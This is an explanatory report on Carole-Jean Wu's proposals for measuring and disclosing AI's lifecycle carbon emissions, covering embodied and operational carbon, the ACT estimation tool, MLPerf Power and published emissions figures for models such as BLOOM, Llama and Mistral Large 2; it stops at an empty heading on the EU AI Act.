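# Carole-Jean Wu's proposals for measuring, reporting and governing AI's environmental costs

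## Counting AI's emissions from manufacture to use

Carole-Jean Wu is a computer architect at Meta who studies the energy use and emissions of artificial intelligence. A biography for a talk Wu gave at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists Wu as Director of AI Research, leading the Systems and Machine Learning Research team. Meta's staff page *Carole-Jean Wu* still lists an older title, research scientist, though its list of papers runs to April 2026. Wu is also a founding member and a vice president of MLCommons, the non-profit consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests for AI hardware, and was a tenured professor at Arizona State University before joining Meta.

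Since 2021 Wu has argued for five changes, mostly in papers with many co-authors. Developers should count emissions over the whole life of a model and its hardware, starting at the factory. The field needs standard, easy-to-adopt metrics for energy and carbon. Researchers should publish the emissions of their work with the results. Data centers should move computing to times and places where electricity is cleaner. Companies should keep their hardware in service for longer, so that each machine does more work for the emissions from making it. *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2021), a paper by 25 authors at what was then Facebook AI, contains all five proposals. Counting comes first because a company that does not know where its emissions arise cannot tell whether a change has lowered them or only moved them.

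### The terms of the count

Operational carbon is the emissions from generating the electricity that hardware uses while it runs. Embodied carbon is the emissions from making the hardware and building the data center, which occur before the hardware runs. Lifecycle carbon is the sum of the two, and some authors also include transport and disposal. Emissions are measured in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. Operational carbon is calculated by multiplying the machines' electricity use by the data center's overhead factor for cooling and power delivery, and then by the carbon intensity of the electricity supply, in emissions per kilowatt-hour.

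Companies report their emissions under another scheme, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, such as those from fuel burned in its own buildings. Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers those of its suppliers and customers. In *Beyond Efficiency*, Wu, Acun and colleagues (2024) equate a data center's operational carbon with its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions combined, and its embodied carbon with the part of Scope 3 that comes from construction and hardware manufacturing.

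Scope 2 emissions can be calculated in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. Market-based accounting credits the company with the clean power it has bought, even if that power never reaches the data center. Current rules let a company match a year's consumption against clean power from anywhere in a very wide market, such as the United States and Canada combined. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google staff of the company's own chips, gives the carbon intensity of Google's electricity in 2023 as 366 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour by location and 135 by market, a 2.7-fold difference.

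### The 2021 study

Wu and colleagues examined six models in daily use at Facebook, one that translates text and five that rank and recommend content. These accounted for the vast majority of the computing the company used for predictions. The team measured the models' energy use, applied location-based carbon intensities and assumed an overhead of 1.1, meaning the building uses an extra 0.1 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers.

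Wu and colleagues followed a model through four phases, whereas earlier estimates had mostly covered a single training run. In the data phase, engineers collect, store and prepare data. In experimentation, they try out many candidate designs. In training, they fit the chosen design on full production data. In inference, the finished model answers requests, which at Facebook meant trillions of predictions a day. Training jobs varied widely in size. Half of the training experiments in the research cluster needed no more than 1.5 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and 99% needed no more than 24, but some trillion-parameter models took over 500. A typical production training job took about 3 GPU-days, and one at the 99th percentile took 125.

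The company's AI infrastructure devoted roughly 10% of its power capacity to experimentation, 20% to training and 70% to inference. For one recommendation model, RM1, the team could also separate out the data phase, which used 31% of the model's energy. Experimentation and training used 29%, and inference used 40%. Counting only RM1's training would have missed at least 70% of its energy use.

The average training footprint was 1.8 times that of Meena, a Google chatbot model, and about a third of that of OpenAI's GPT-3. Model size was a poor guide to training emissions. Google's Switch Transformer, with 1.5 trillion parameters, caused much lower emissions in training than the smaller GPT-3 because it uses only part of its network at a time. Training and inference produced about the same emissions for the five recommendation models, whereas for the translation model inference produced 65%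 and training 35%.

### One translation model, worked through

Those percentages can be used to estimate how much of a model's emissions a training figure leaves out. In 2024 Wu, Acun and colleagues put the emissions from training the translation model at 45.2 tonnes. If that is 35% of operational carbon, operational carbon is 45.2 ÷ 0.35, or about 129 tonnes. The 2021 study found that operational carbon was roughly 70% of the lifecycle total for its large models, which would put the translation model's total at 129 ÷ 0.70, or about 184 tonnes, roughly four times the training figure.

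*Beyond Efficiency* uses rounder ratios for the same model. It puts inference at twice training, or 90.4 tonnes, for an operational total of 135.6 tonnes. Embodied carbon is half of that, or 67.8 tonnes, which brings the overall total to about 203 tonnes. The extra 19 tonnes compared with the other paper come only from rounding the ratio of inference to training from 65:35 up to 2:1 and the embodied share of the total from 30% up to a third.

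Neither total is precise to three significant figures. The 45.2-tonne figure assumes one fixed carbon intensity for all the models compared, while the 2021 ratios use location-based intensities. This choice can change the result. Wu and colleagues note that for BLOOM, an open language model in the same comparison, using the actual grid's intensity gives 30 tonnes. The totals may also be too low. The 2021 study counts inference only over the period of offline training, so it omits later emissions from models that stay in service longer. Its emissions breakdown covers offline training, online training and inference, but not data storage and preparation, which took 31% of RM1's energy. Despite these limitations, the rough multiple holds, and a published training figure for a widely used model is likely to be a quarter of the lifecycle total or less.

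### How firm is the embodied part?

Wu and colleagues based their operational figures on metered electricity. For the embodied figures, they had next to no public data in 2021 on the manufacture of AI accelerators, so they used Apple's environmental report for a 2019 Mac Pro workstation with a 28-core processor and two AMD graphics cards. They assumed that making a GPU server emitted about the same amount of CO2, 2,000 kg, and that making a server without GPUs emitted half as much. (Schneider and colleagues quote the GPU server estimate as 1,808 kg.) They acknowledged that a proper assessment of the real hardware would be better, and Wu later helped to build ACT, a model that estimates embodied carbon from a chip's design.

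A server outlives any one task, so each task has to carry a share of its manufacture. In the 2022 conference version of the paper, Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, in *Sustainable AI*, print the rule: multiply the machine's embodied carbon by the time the task takes and divide by the machine's lifetime. The equation leaves out utilization, the fraction of its life that the machine spends on useful work, but the text assumes 30 to 60% over a life of 3 to 5 years. With utilization put in, the rule becomes a price per hour:

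embodied carbon per useful hour = M ÷ (L × 8,760 × U)

Here M is the embodied carbon of the machine in kilograms, L its life in years, 8,760 the number of hours in a year and U the utilization. Five years at 60% utilization gives 2,000 ÷ 26,280, or 0.08 kg, while three years at 30% gives 2,000 ÷ 7,884, or 0.25 kg. The study's own ranges for lifetime and utilization therefore change the result by a factor of more than three, even with the Mac Pro estimate held fixed. The low end of the utilization range is realistic, since most experiments in Facebook's research cluster kept their GPUs only 30 to 50% busy.

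Later work suggests that the workstation understates the emissions from making an AI server. Google's TPU machines, each with four or eight of the company's AI chips and a host computer, have embodied emissions of between 2,300 and 4,672 kg, according to Schneider and colleagues. Using 4,672 kg in the formula raises the unfavorable case to 0.59 kg per useful hour. For Nvidia hardware, the best recent source is *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026), in which Morand, Névéol and Ligozat estimate 225 kg for making one H100 card. Nvidia's own figure for a board with eight of them works out to 164 kg each. Eight cards therefore account for 1,300 to 1,800 kg. Morand and colleagues estimate that the cards contribute about as much to the total as the rest of the server, so a complete machine would come to between 2,600 and 3,600 kg, which is within Google's range and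 well above 2,000 kg.

The newer numbers are still uncertain. The Google team reviews six public assessments of ordinary servers, whose estimates range from 423 to 15,593 kg. Even for the H100, the two estimates agree more closely on the total than on its parts. Morand and colleagues assign 176 kg to the memory, while Nvidia assigns it 68 kg.

### Does manufacturing dominate?

Wu and co-authors have said repeatedly that embodied carbon is becoming the dominant part of computing's footprint, though their wording has varied. In the 2021 introduction, they described it as becoming "a dominating factor" for AI. In the 2022 version, they softened that sentence to "a growing factor" but kept "the dominating source" later in the paper. They repeated the stronger phrase in the 2024 paper, for computing in general.

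Under location-based accounting, the 2021 data show a split of about 30% embodied to 70% operational emissions. Embodied emissions, which come from manufacturing, exceed operational emissions only after the company subtracts the clean power it has bought. With a 30/70 split, that happens once purchases cancel more than about 57% of operational emissions. Google's purchases canceled 63% in 2023. At that rate, embodied carbon would have been 54% of the total for Facebook's models.

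The results for Google's chips are different. Schneider and colleagues measured power at the machines' power supplies every five minutes across the fleet, then extrapolated from a representative month to a six-year life. They modeled manufacturing emissions from parts lists, chip dimensions and factory yields, which is far more detailed than using a workstation's footprint as a stand-in, but still a model. Embodied carbon was 9 to 11% of the total for the study's five chips under location-based accounting, and 20 to 26% under market-based accounting. The table shows the results for one of these chips, the 2024 TPU v6e. Its embodied carbon is fixed at 692 kg per chip, and only the accounting for electricity changes. Hourly matching is a stricter form of market-based accounting that counts clean power only if it is generated on the same grid in the same hour.

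| Treatment of electricity | Grams of CO2e per kWh | Lifetime operational carbon (kg) | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 366 | 5,759 | 11% |
| Hourly matching | 212 | 3,305 | 17% |
| Market-based | 135 | 2,141 | 24% |
| Hypothetical: 90% clean power, matched hourly | about 31 | about 509 | about 58% |

Manufacturing's share of location-based emissions was 30% at Facebook and is about 10% at Google. Service life explains some of the gap. Google assumes six years, and every extra year adds emissions from electricity but none from manufacturing; with a three-year life, the TPU v5e's embodied share would rise from 11% to about 20%. The rest of the gap is presumably due to how hard the machines run and how much power they draw. A TPU v6e machine, with its cooling, causes about 0.9 kg of location-based emissions per hour switched on, several times the 0.08 to 0.25 kg per hour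 attributed to manufacturing under the 2021 assumptions. Accounting alone cannot explain the gap, since both shares leave out purchases of clean power, and the manufacturing estimate cannot explain it either, because Google's machines embody more carbon than the Mac Pro figure.

Wu and colleagues also read company reports as showing that construction and hardware manufacturing made up 67.9% of data-center emissions at Meta in 2022, 51.7% at Oracle, 47.4% at Google and 40.1% at Microsoft. These shares reflect annual accounting rather than emissions over a machine's lifetime. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol requires a company to count all the emissions from manufacturing a server in the year of purchase, but only one year of emissions from its electricity. For example, making and shipping a TPU v5e chip and its part of the host machine emits 344 kg, and market-based electricity adds 1,154 kg over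 six years, or 192 kg a year. Manufacturing is therefore 64% of the total in the first year's accounts but 23% over the chip's life. A company that is rapidly expanding its fleet has many machines in their first year, so hardware's share of emissions in its annual report will be larger than its share over the machines' lifetime. The reports also cover more than AI hardware.

*Beyond Efficiency* also cites the iPhone, for which manufacturing rose from 49% of lifecycle emissions in 2008 to 83% in 2023. This is weaker support, because a phone runs on a small battery and is idle for much of the day, while an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts around the clock. Ordinary servers fall between the two, and it is hard to generalize about them. Manufacturing accounts for 49.8% of emissions for the Dell model that Wu and colleagues cite, while the assessments in the Google review range from 3% to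 61% for two Lenovo machines, depending on the assumptions.

Independent work on Nvidia's chips agrees with Google on the main point. In 2025, Falk and colleagues published a cradle-to-grave assessment of the Nvidia A100, the standard AI training card of the early 2020s. Morand and colleagues, who are critical of the industry's growth, cite it for the finding that most of the lifecycle damage from AI cards comes from their use, especially for greenhouse gases. Calling manufacturing emissions "dominating" is therefore wrong for AI chips in service today by location-based accounting and, on Google's figures, by market-based accounting as well. The claim is sound as a forecast for very clean grids, provided that factories do not cut their emissions at the same pace. If they did, Schneider and colleagues calculate that manufacture and use would produce roughly equal emissions.

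Embodied carbon is still substantial, and it changes over time. Morand and colleagues estimate that making one Nvidia workstation card emitted about 50 kg in 2013 and about 200 kg for recent models. Nvidia's quarterly sales of AI cards rose from around 200,000 at the start of 2022 to more than a million by the end of 2024. Morand and colleagues estimate that manufacturing the cards sold in the year to September 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes, with a range from 430,000 to 1,074,000. Embodied carbon per chip is also rising at Google, mostly because of memory, but its newer chips do so much more work that embodied carbon per quintillion operations fell from 103 grams for the v5e to 38 grams for the v6e. Whether total manufacturing emissions also fall depends on how many chips the companies buy.

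### What a carbon count leaves out

Carbon is the best documented of AI's environmental effects, but it is a poor proxy for some of the others. In the model of Morand and colleagues, making an A100 card emits 123 kg of CO2e, close to the 126 kg estimated in a study for the French environment agency ADEME. The processor and memory chips cause nearly three quarters of those emissions, while almost all of the metal depletion comes from the rest of the card, chiefly the heat sink and the circuit board. Halving the emissions from making the memory could therefore leave metal depletion almost unchanged. Likewise, a contract for wind power lowers market-based emissions but does not reduce the amount of copper or gold used.

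Estimates for metals are rougher than those for carbon. Morand and colleagues express depletion in kilograms of antimony equivalent, a unit that weights each metal by its scarcity. Their model uses the same constant for every card's board and heat sink, so all six cards in their comparison with ADEME come out at about 0.006 kg, whereas ADEME's figures range from 0.0025 to 0.006 kg. The flat trend in metal use per card since 2013 is therefore largely a result of the method. The growth in total metal use is a more reliable finding because it follows from sales.

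Which hardware components matter also depends on the impact being measured. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), an assessment of the speech model Moshi, attributes most of the embodied impact to GPUs and memory, but for resource depletion it adds power supplies, which discussions of AI's carbon rarely mention. Data centers also evaporate water for cooling, and the power stations that supply them use more, so each kilowatt-hour has both a carbon and a water footprint, in proportions that depend on the power station. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, finds that studies usually treat energy, carbon, water and electronic waste separately despite these links.

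Wu's 2024 paper discusses electronic waste, repair and the recovery of metals from old circuit boards, but the accounts in her papers are in CO2e. A fuller account would be difficult to produce at present. Morand and colleagues covered only carbon and metals because there are no recent, good-quality open data on the water use and toxicity of computing equipment. Data on what happens to the equipment after disposal are also lacking.

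## Standard metrics and tools for energy and carbon

Published estimates of the carbon embodied in an ordinary server differ more than thirtyfold, and it is unclear from the figures alone how much of that spread comes from the servers and how much from the methods. Wu proposes a common way of measuring. The 2021 Facebook study called for simple metrics and for telemetry, meaning software that records energy and emissions as programs run. In a 2023 interview with HiPEAC, a European computing network, titled *To minimize computing’s carbon footprint, the first step is to quantify lifecycle emissions*, Wu complained that computers had neither standard metrics nor public tools that standardize the measurement. Wu had helped to build two tools that were already public, ACT and Carbon Explorer, and mentioned both, but the field had not agreed on how to measure.

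By the end of 2024, Wu's request had become stricter. In *Scaling AI Sustainably*, Wu, Acun and colleagues (2024) called for a "standard, scientifically rigorous emission accounting methodology for AI" that would also be easy to use, and described the existing tools as initial steps. Rigor and ease of use are hard to combine, because a rigorous method needs measurements that few companies have or want to share, and easier methods rely on averages and assumptions instead.

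### How ACT estimates a chip's carbon

ACT, the Architectural Carbon Modeling Tool, is on the easy side. Engineers choose between chip designs long before a factory makes anything, so they need an estimate based on what they already know, such as the chip's area and the manufacturing process. Gupta, Elgamal and colleagues (2022), in *ACT*, a Harvard and Meta team that included Wu, provide one:

embodied carbon of a chip = area × (CI × EPA + GPA + MPA) ÷ yield

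EPA is the electricity the factory uses per square centimeter of silicon, and CI is the carbon intensity of that electricity. Multiplying them gives the emissions from electricity. GPA adds the greenhouse gases that escape from etching and other chemical steps, and MPA adds the emissions from obtaining raw materials. Yield is the fraction of chips that work. Dividing by yield assigns the emissions from scrapped chips to the working ones.

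The table shows the formula's results for four generations of manufacturing process. The calculations use the paper's parameters, the Taiwanese grid at 583 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and a factory that destroys 95% of its process gases. The 80% yield is an assumption for illustration. All figures are in kilograms of CO2 per square centimeter.

| Process | Electricity | Gases | Raw materials | Total after dividing by yield |
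|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm (oldest) | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 7 nm | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 2.17 |
| 5 nm | 1.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 3.17 |
| 3 nm (newest) | 1.60 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 3.22 |

Newer processes emit more per unit of area, mostly because they need more electricity. If the 7 nm factory ran on solar power at 41 grams per kilowatt-hour, its total would fall from 2.17 to 1.14 kg. Clean power cannot lower it much further, because the gases and raw materials remain. (The paper's own summary of parameters lists 0.1 to 0.4 kg for this total, which cannot be right when raw materials alone contribute 0.5 kg.)

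For a whole device, ACT adds the carbon from manufacturing memory and storage, at 65 grams per gigabyte for recent server memory and about 6 grams per gigabyte for recent flash storage. It also adds 150 grams for each chip's packaging. It then assigns each task a share of the total based on running time, as the 2021 study did, and adds the operational carbon.

In one case study, Gupta and colleagues modeled accelerators for processing images at 30 frames per second. The designs had 64 to 2,048 multiply-accumulate units, the circuits that do most of a neural network's arithmetic. Of the designs that met the target, the one with the least embodied carbon had 256 units and embodied 16 grams of CO2. The fastest design embodied 3.3 times as much, about 53 grams, and overshot the target ninefold. The most energy-efficient design embodied 1.4 times as much as the 256-unit design, about 22 grams,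 and overshot the target threefold.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that designers should build no more hardware than the task requires. That holds for a phone camera, which has no use for 270 frames per second. But a data center could fill the spare capacity with other work, and the fastest design embodies a little over a third as much carbon per frame of capacity as the smallest.

### How far to trust the estimates

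Gupta and colleagues compared ACT's estimates with manufacturers' assessments and found large differences. For the memory in a Dell R740 server, the published assessment gives 533 kg and ACT gives 64 kg. For the server's 31 terabytes of flash storage, the figures are 3,373 and 583 kg. The team attributes the gaps to old data in the assessments, which assumed memory several generations behind what Dell installed. This explains only part of the difference, because ACT still gave 329 kg for the memory and 1,440 kg for the storage when the team set it to the older technology.

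The results for Apple devices are closer. ACT estimates 17 kg for the chips in an iPhone 11, against 23 kg derived from Apple's report, and 21 kg for those in an iPad, against 28 kg. But Apple does not publish a figure for the chips alone, so the team estimated it as 44% of each device's manufacturing emissions, the average share across Apple's products. None of these comparisons tests ACT against metered emissions from a factory. Gupta and colleagues describe their model as a lower bound because it omits emissions from building factories and the machines inside them. They also advise caution when using it to report a complete device's emissions, because chips account for only about 70 to 80% of the embodied carbon in the phone and server they examined.

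ACT also gives a single figure even though its inputs vary. *CarbonClarity* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025), from a Cornell Tech team that includes Gupta, replaces each input with a range of values weighted by likelihood. For a 7 nm chip, it gives an average of 2.52 kg per square centimeter, with a 5% chance that the true figure exceeds 4.13 kg. For 28 nm, the figures are 1.18 and 1.92 kg. The year of manufacture also matters, because factories improve with practice. The energy efficiency of one 28 nm process rose 2.6-fold in its first three years of mass production. Estimates of escaping gases are even less reliable, with an error of 300% for one gas, sulfur hexafluoride.

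Large AI chips embody more carbon per unit of area because a smaller share of them work. Chen and colleagues calculate this share, called the yield, as e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the chip's area. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 90% of 1 cm² chips work but only 45% of 8 cm² chips do. Each working 8 cm² chip therefore embodies sixteen times as much carbon as a working 1 cm² chip, for eight times the area.

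These uncertainties matter less for comparing designs than for reporting totals. If two candidate chips would come from the same factory, an error in estimating the factory's gas emissions affects both, so their ranking may stay the same. The same error would make a company's published total inaccurate.

In the latest version of the tool, *Architecture Carbon Tool v3*, Lee, Lewis and colleagues (2026), including Wu, add models for circuit boards, batteries, capacitors and structural materials, as well as grid data by country and year. The tool is still meant for comparison, and they state that its quick, approximate results are not for formal audits. In Wu and Gupta (2022), *Designing low-carbon computers with an architectural carbon modeling tool*, Wu hopes for something more ambitious, "the equivalent of a nutrition label on any computing equipment". Such a label would need figures that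 an outsider could check.

One of the new features uses a rough shortcut. Lee and colleagues estimate that moving the manufacture of a Dell R740's processors, memory and storage from Taiwan to the United States would cut their emissions by 39%, from 1,518 to 926 kg. The tool scales each component's whole footprint by the ratio of the two grids' carbon intensities, but emissions from process gases and raw materials do not depend on the grid. In the 7 nm example above, electricity causes about half of the emissions, so a grid 39% cleaner would cut them by roughly 20%.

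Better data on components would help more than adding features to the tools. Wu and colleagues report that Meta has begun building a dataset of embodied carbon estimates covering the hundreds of millions of components in its data centers. Chen and colleagues report that the company has used ACT in its internal accounting. Meta (2025) has since described a method that uses AI to improve its estimates of hardware emissions, and plans to release the method through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs. An open method would let other companies repeat the calculation, although they would still need component data from their own suppliers.

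### Why one number is not enough

Even a perfect carbon figure is not enough to choose a chip design, because a slow chip can have low emissions but do little work. ACT therefore includes metrics that multiply embodied carbon by running time or energy, with different weights. For the image accelerator, the 2,048-unit design is best on speed, the 1,024-unit design on carbon times delay, and the 128-unit design on a metric that squares carbon.

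ACT's carbon-delay product leaves out the emissions from running the chip. Total carbon-delay product, a later metric that Wu helped to develop, includes them:

total carbon-delay product = lifecycle carbon × running time

Suppose one chip has lifecycle carbon of 100 kg and finishes a task in 1.0 second, while another has 70 kg and takes 1.5 seconds. The second chip has 30% less carbon, but the first scores better on total carbon-delay product, with 100 kg-seconds against 105.

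The product is proportional to emissions per task if both chips stay busy for the same service life. The 70 kg chip needs 1.5 seconds per task and the other needs 1.0 second, so the 70 kg chip completes two thirds as many tasks and emits 5% more per task. If there is too little work to keep either chip busy, the faster chip's extra capacity is wasted and the 70 kg chip is the better choice. The metric therefore suits a busy data center better than a device that sits idle. A 5% difference also means little when the embodied part of each total could be off by half.

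Operational carbon raises a similar problem, because the carbon intensity of electricity can mean either an average or a marginal emission rate. The average rate is a grid's total emissions divided by its total output. The marginal rate is the emission rate of the power plant that increases its output when demand rises. If wind supplies 60% of a grid's electricity and gas 40%, ACT's figures of 11 and 490 grams per kilowatt-hour give an average of about 203 grams. But an extra computing job causes 490 grams per kilowatt-hour if a gas plant supplies its power, or about 11 if the grid has surplus wind.

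Wu and colleagues compared hourly average and marginal rates for 2022 on the California grid and on PJM, which serves much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. Marginal rates were higher than average rates on both grids. In California they also varied more, which the team attributes to the state's large supply of daytime solar power. A data center that schedules its work by the average rate could therefore misjudge how much a shift in timing saves.

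The average rate suits an annual inventory because, if every customer uses it, their reports add up to the grid's actual emissions. The marginal rate better describes the effect of running one more job, but when it is higher than the average, reports that use it add up to too much. Wu and colleagues say the average is more commonly used, and they leave open which rate companies should use at scale for moving computing or buying renewable power.

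### Energy in the industry's speed benchmark

The 2021 study proposed using MLPerf to standardize the measurement of energy or carbon alongside speed. MLPerf already had agreed tasks, rules and participants. In slides for a talk, Wu (2024) again included MLPerf, placing it and an Open Compute Project standard next to "Metrics & Accounting".

MLPerf Power implements the energy part of this proposal. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes rules for measuring the power a whole system draws while it runs a standard MLPerf task. Participants measure small servers and edge devices with a certified power meter at the wall. Meters are impractical for large training clusters, so participants combine readings from the hardware's own sensors with estimates for network switches.

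Many energy estimates multiply running time by a chip's thermal design power, the heat its cooling must handle, instead of metering the power the chip draws. Tschand and colleagues say this method often greatly overstates real use. In *Scaling AI Sustainably*, Wu and colleagues quote one such estimate, of 2,290 tonnes of emissions from training Meta's Llama 3, based on 700 watts per GPU.

More than 20 organizations, including Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Google, Dell and Meta, developed the method. The paper analyzes 1,841 measurements from 60 systems. Energy efficiency improved more than a hundredfold in about a year for newer language-model tasks, but has leveled off for older tasks such as image classification. Companies chose which systems to enter and had a strong incentive to tune them, so the results may not reflect ordinary use.

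Power data is scarcest for the largest systems. Training entries with power data reach about 500 kW, but the largest training entries, which Tschand and colleagues estimate at around 10 MW, include only speed. Cooling is also counted unevenly, because a server's own fans count toward its power, while a liquid-cooled machine shares its cooling with the rest of the building. MLCommons says its most critical short-term need is more submissions.

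MLPerf Power does not measure carbon. MLCommons recommends that later work include tools for estimating it, and notes that these would have to account for the workload and the emissions of the power source. Such tools would cover operational carbon but not embodied carbon, which would require manufacturing data that a power meter can't supply.

### Standards in late 2026

AI researchers still have no common method for reporting environmental effects, five years after the first request for one. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026) used a language model to review the 5,285 papers accepted for the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Few of the papers considered environmental effects, and those that did had no standard way to report computing cost, power or CO2.

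McGinness and colleagues propose another metric, k, which describes how fast a model's accuracy approaches its ceiling as training emissions accumulate. They fit it to the curve

accuracy = ceiling × (1 − e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t is the energy or CO2 spent so far and t₀ shifts the starting point. A higher k means that the model learns more per gram. They acknowledge that a different curve usually fits better, but prefer this one because it gives a single number to compare. Their software estimates emissions from electricity use and leaves out the hardware's manufacture.

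Among voluntary standards, Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) comes closest to what Wu has asked for. It became the international standard ISO/IEC 21031 in 2024. It multiplies energy by carbon intensity, adds a share of the hardware's embodied carbon, and divides the sum by a unit of work, such as a user or a request. The embodied share depends on how long the software occupies the machine, as in ACT. SCI for AI adapts this approach to AI systems. AI Energy Score, a rating that Hugging Face and Salesforce launched with partners in 2025, is simpler. It compares models by the GPU energy they use to answer a fixed set of queries, so it excludes embodied carbon.

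There is still a tradeoff between ease of use and rigor. In a review of tools for its SCI for AI work, the Green Software Foundation says that one tool, which covers energy, carbon and water, fits the rules of the EU, the United States and China. But it warns that the tool may be adopted slowly because it requires detailed direct measurements.

The IEEE, an engineering association, has a project to standardize the measurement of AI's environmental impacts, and the European Commission is developing its own method. In a paper for the Paris AI summit, the Sustainable AI Coalition (2025) describes four meetings meant to coordinate the IEEE with two other standards bodies, ISO and the International Telecommunication Union. For the United States, Carnegie Mellon University's *Measuring AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint* recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead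 development of metrics covering training, inference, cooling, and the manufacture and disposal of hardware.

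## Publishing emissions with model results, and what EU law requires

In the 2021 paper, Wu and colleagues ask researchers to disclose the operational and embodied carbon of their design in every published paper, without waiting for a common method. Manufacturing figures for AI hardware may be hard to find, so they accept a description of the hardware, the number of machines and the total running time as a first step. They also say every new model should come with a model card, a standard document that describes a model's data, performance and limits. The card should include the carbon footprint of training and running the model. In the 2023 interview with HiPEAC, Wu extended the request to products, saying she hoped that "any computing equipment discloses how green it is".

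The first step lets an outsider make a rough estimate by multiplying the number of machines by the hours they ran, their rated power and the grid's carbon intensity, but the outsider still has to guess how much power the machines drew and where they were. The rule also covers only the runs behind the published results. Wu told HiPEAC that developers typically need dozens of training runs, if not hundreds, to arrive at a final model. Many of those runs are small, however. Facebook gave experimentation about half as much power capacity as training, which suggests that a figure without the experiments leaves out about a third of the computing done before release.

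### Efficiency as a condition of publication

Because reviewers can ignore a carbon figure at the end of a paper, Wu and colleagues also want efficiency to be "an evaluation criterion for publishing ML research" on models that need a lot of computing. They object that the field equates progress with accuracy, however much computing it takes. Raising GPT-3's score on a translation test from 5 to 40 took a model 1,000 times larger. At the Chinese search company Baidu, a thousandfold increase in model size improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 0.030. Wu and colleagues add that even this small gain can make search results significantly better, so a reviewer could not simply dismiss it as waste.

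The proposal is a general direction more than a rule. Researchers should reach competitive accuracy with a fixed or lower environmental footprint, and leaderboards should include a measure of efficiency. Whether researchers meet that goal depends largely on which work they count. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Strubell and co-authors that a brute-force automated search for a good network design can have over 3,000 times the footprint of training without a search. Reporting only the final training run would therefore understate the footprint of the resulting design. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues want comparisons of training algorithms to include the effort spent on tuning each one.

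Experiments that need less computation would make the criterion easier to meet. In one study Wu co-authored, testing recommendation algorithms on a well-chosen 10% of the data ranked them in nearly the same order as testing on the full set, and ran 5.8 times faster on average.

A strict criterion could also reject good ideas too early. Facebook's engineers cut the power needed to serve the company's translation model by a factor of 810 from its first version. Storing frequently used results gave a factor of 6.7, moving from ordinary processors to GPUs gave 10.1, and lower numerical precision and better software gave 12. A reviewer who judged the first version on efficiency would not have seen these later savings. Efficient research also does not keep total consumption down. Optimization reduced the power footprint of Facebook's AI by an average of 20% every six months, but the company's electricity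 demand for AI still rose.

With so few NeurIPS 2025 papers considering environmental effects at all, conferences are far from making authors compete on them.

### What developers have published

Model developers have done somewhat better. In 2024 Wu and colleagues listed five models from the previous three years whose developers had published carbon impact statements. They were Hugging Face's BLOOM, Google's GLaM, and three from Wu's employer, Meta (OPT, Llama 2 and the translation model NLLB). Wu and colleagues argue that transparent disclosure "drives forward progress", but their list shows only that some developers published figures, not that they or anyone else then built models differently.

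The table gives figures from developers' own papers, model cards and announcements, including some that came out after Wu's list.

| Model | Published emissions | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 50.5 tonnes | Training, idle machines, hardware manufacture |
| OPT-175B (2022) | 75 tonnes | Training |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 539 tonnes | Training, from the chips' rated power |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 2,290 tonnes | Training, from the chips' rated power |
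| Llama 4 (2025) | 1,999 tonnes by location, 0 by market | Training, from the chips' rated power |
| Mistral Large 2 (2025) | 20,400 tonnes | Training, 18 months of use, hardware manufacture |
| Gemini app (2025) | 0.03 grams per median text prompt | Use, market-based |

Ranking the models by these numbers would be a mistake because their scopes differ so much. Only about 25 of BLOOM's 50.5 tonnes came from the electricity the machines used while computing, and Meta's method for Llama would have left out most of the rest.

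Llama 3's energy use can be estimated from hardware and running time alone. Meta's model card gives 7.7 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 cards. At the rated 700 watts per card, that is 5.4 million kilowatt-hours. Dividing the 2,290 tonnes of emissions by that energy gives about 425 grams per kilowatt-hour, roughly the US grid average plus a tenth for cooling and power delivery. Rated power tends to overstate consumption, but the estimate omits the processors, memory and network equipment around the GPUs, so it could be too high or too low.

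The card also leaves out emissions from manufacturing, which can be estimated from the figures in the first section. With eight GPUs to a server, the training took about 960,000 server-hours. If making each server emits 2,600 to 3,600 kg, and the server works 30 to 60% of the time over a life of three to five years, manufacturing adds 95 to 440 tonnes, or 4 to 19%. The emissions from using Llama 3 could be far larger, but Meta can't measure them because anyone can download the model and run it. For open models, a card could at best give the energy needed for a standard task on named hardware.

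Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 gives two emissions totals for the same training. The market-based total is zero because it counts Meta's clean-power purchases, and a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that training caused no emissions. The card has no entry for Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta used as a teacher in training the two models it released.

The French company Mistral has come closest of the large developers to what Wu asked for. In July 2025 it published a lifecycle assessment made with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the environment agency ADEME. The assessment covers water and metals as well as emissions, and puts the emissions from a 400-token answer, about a page of text, at 1.14 grams of CO2e. But its headline total combines training with use, so outsiders cannot compare the model's training emissions with those of other models.

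Google and OpenAI have published figures for the use of their models, without accompanying figures for training. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling. The 0.03 grams of emissions in the table reflect the company's clean-power purchases. At the 2023 location-based emissions rate for Google's electricity, 366 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same prompt would cause about 0.09 grams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, but gave no method.

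### What the AI Act requires

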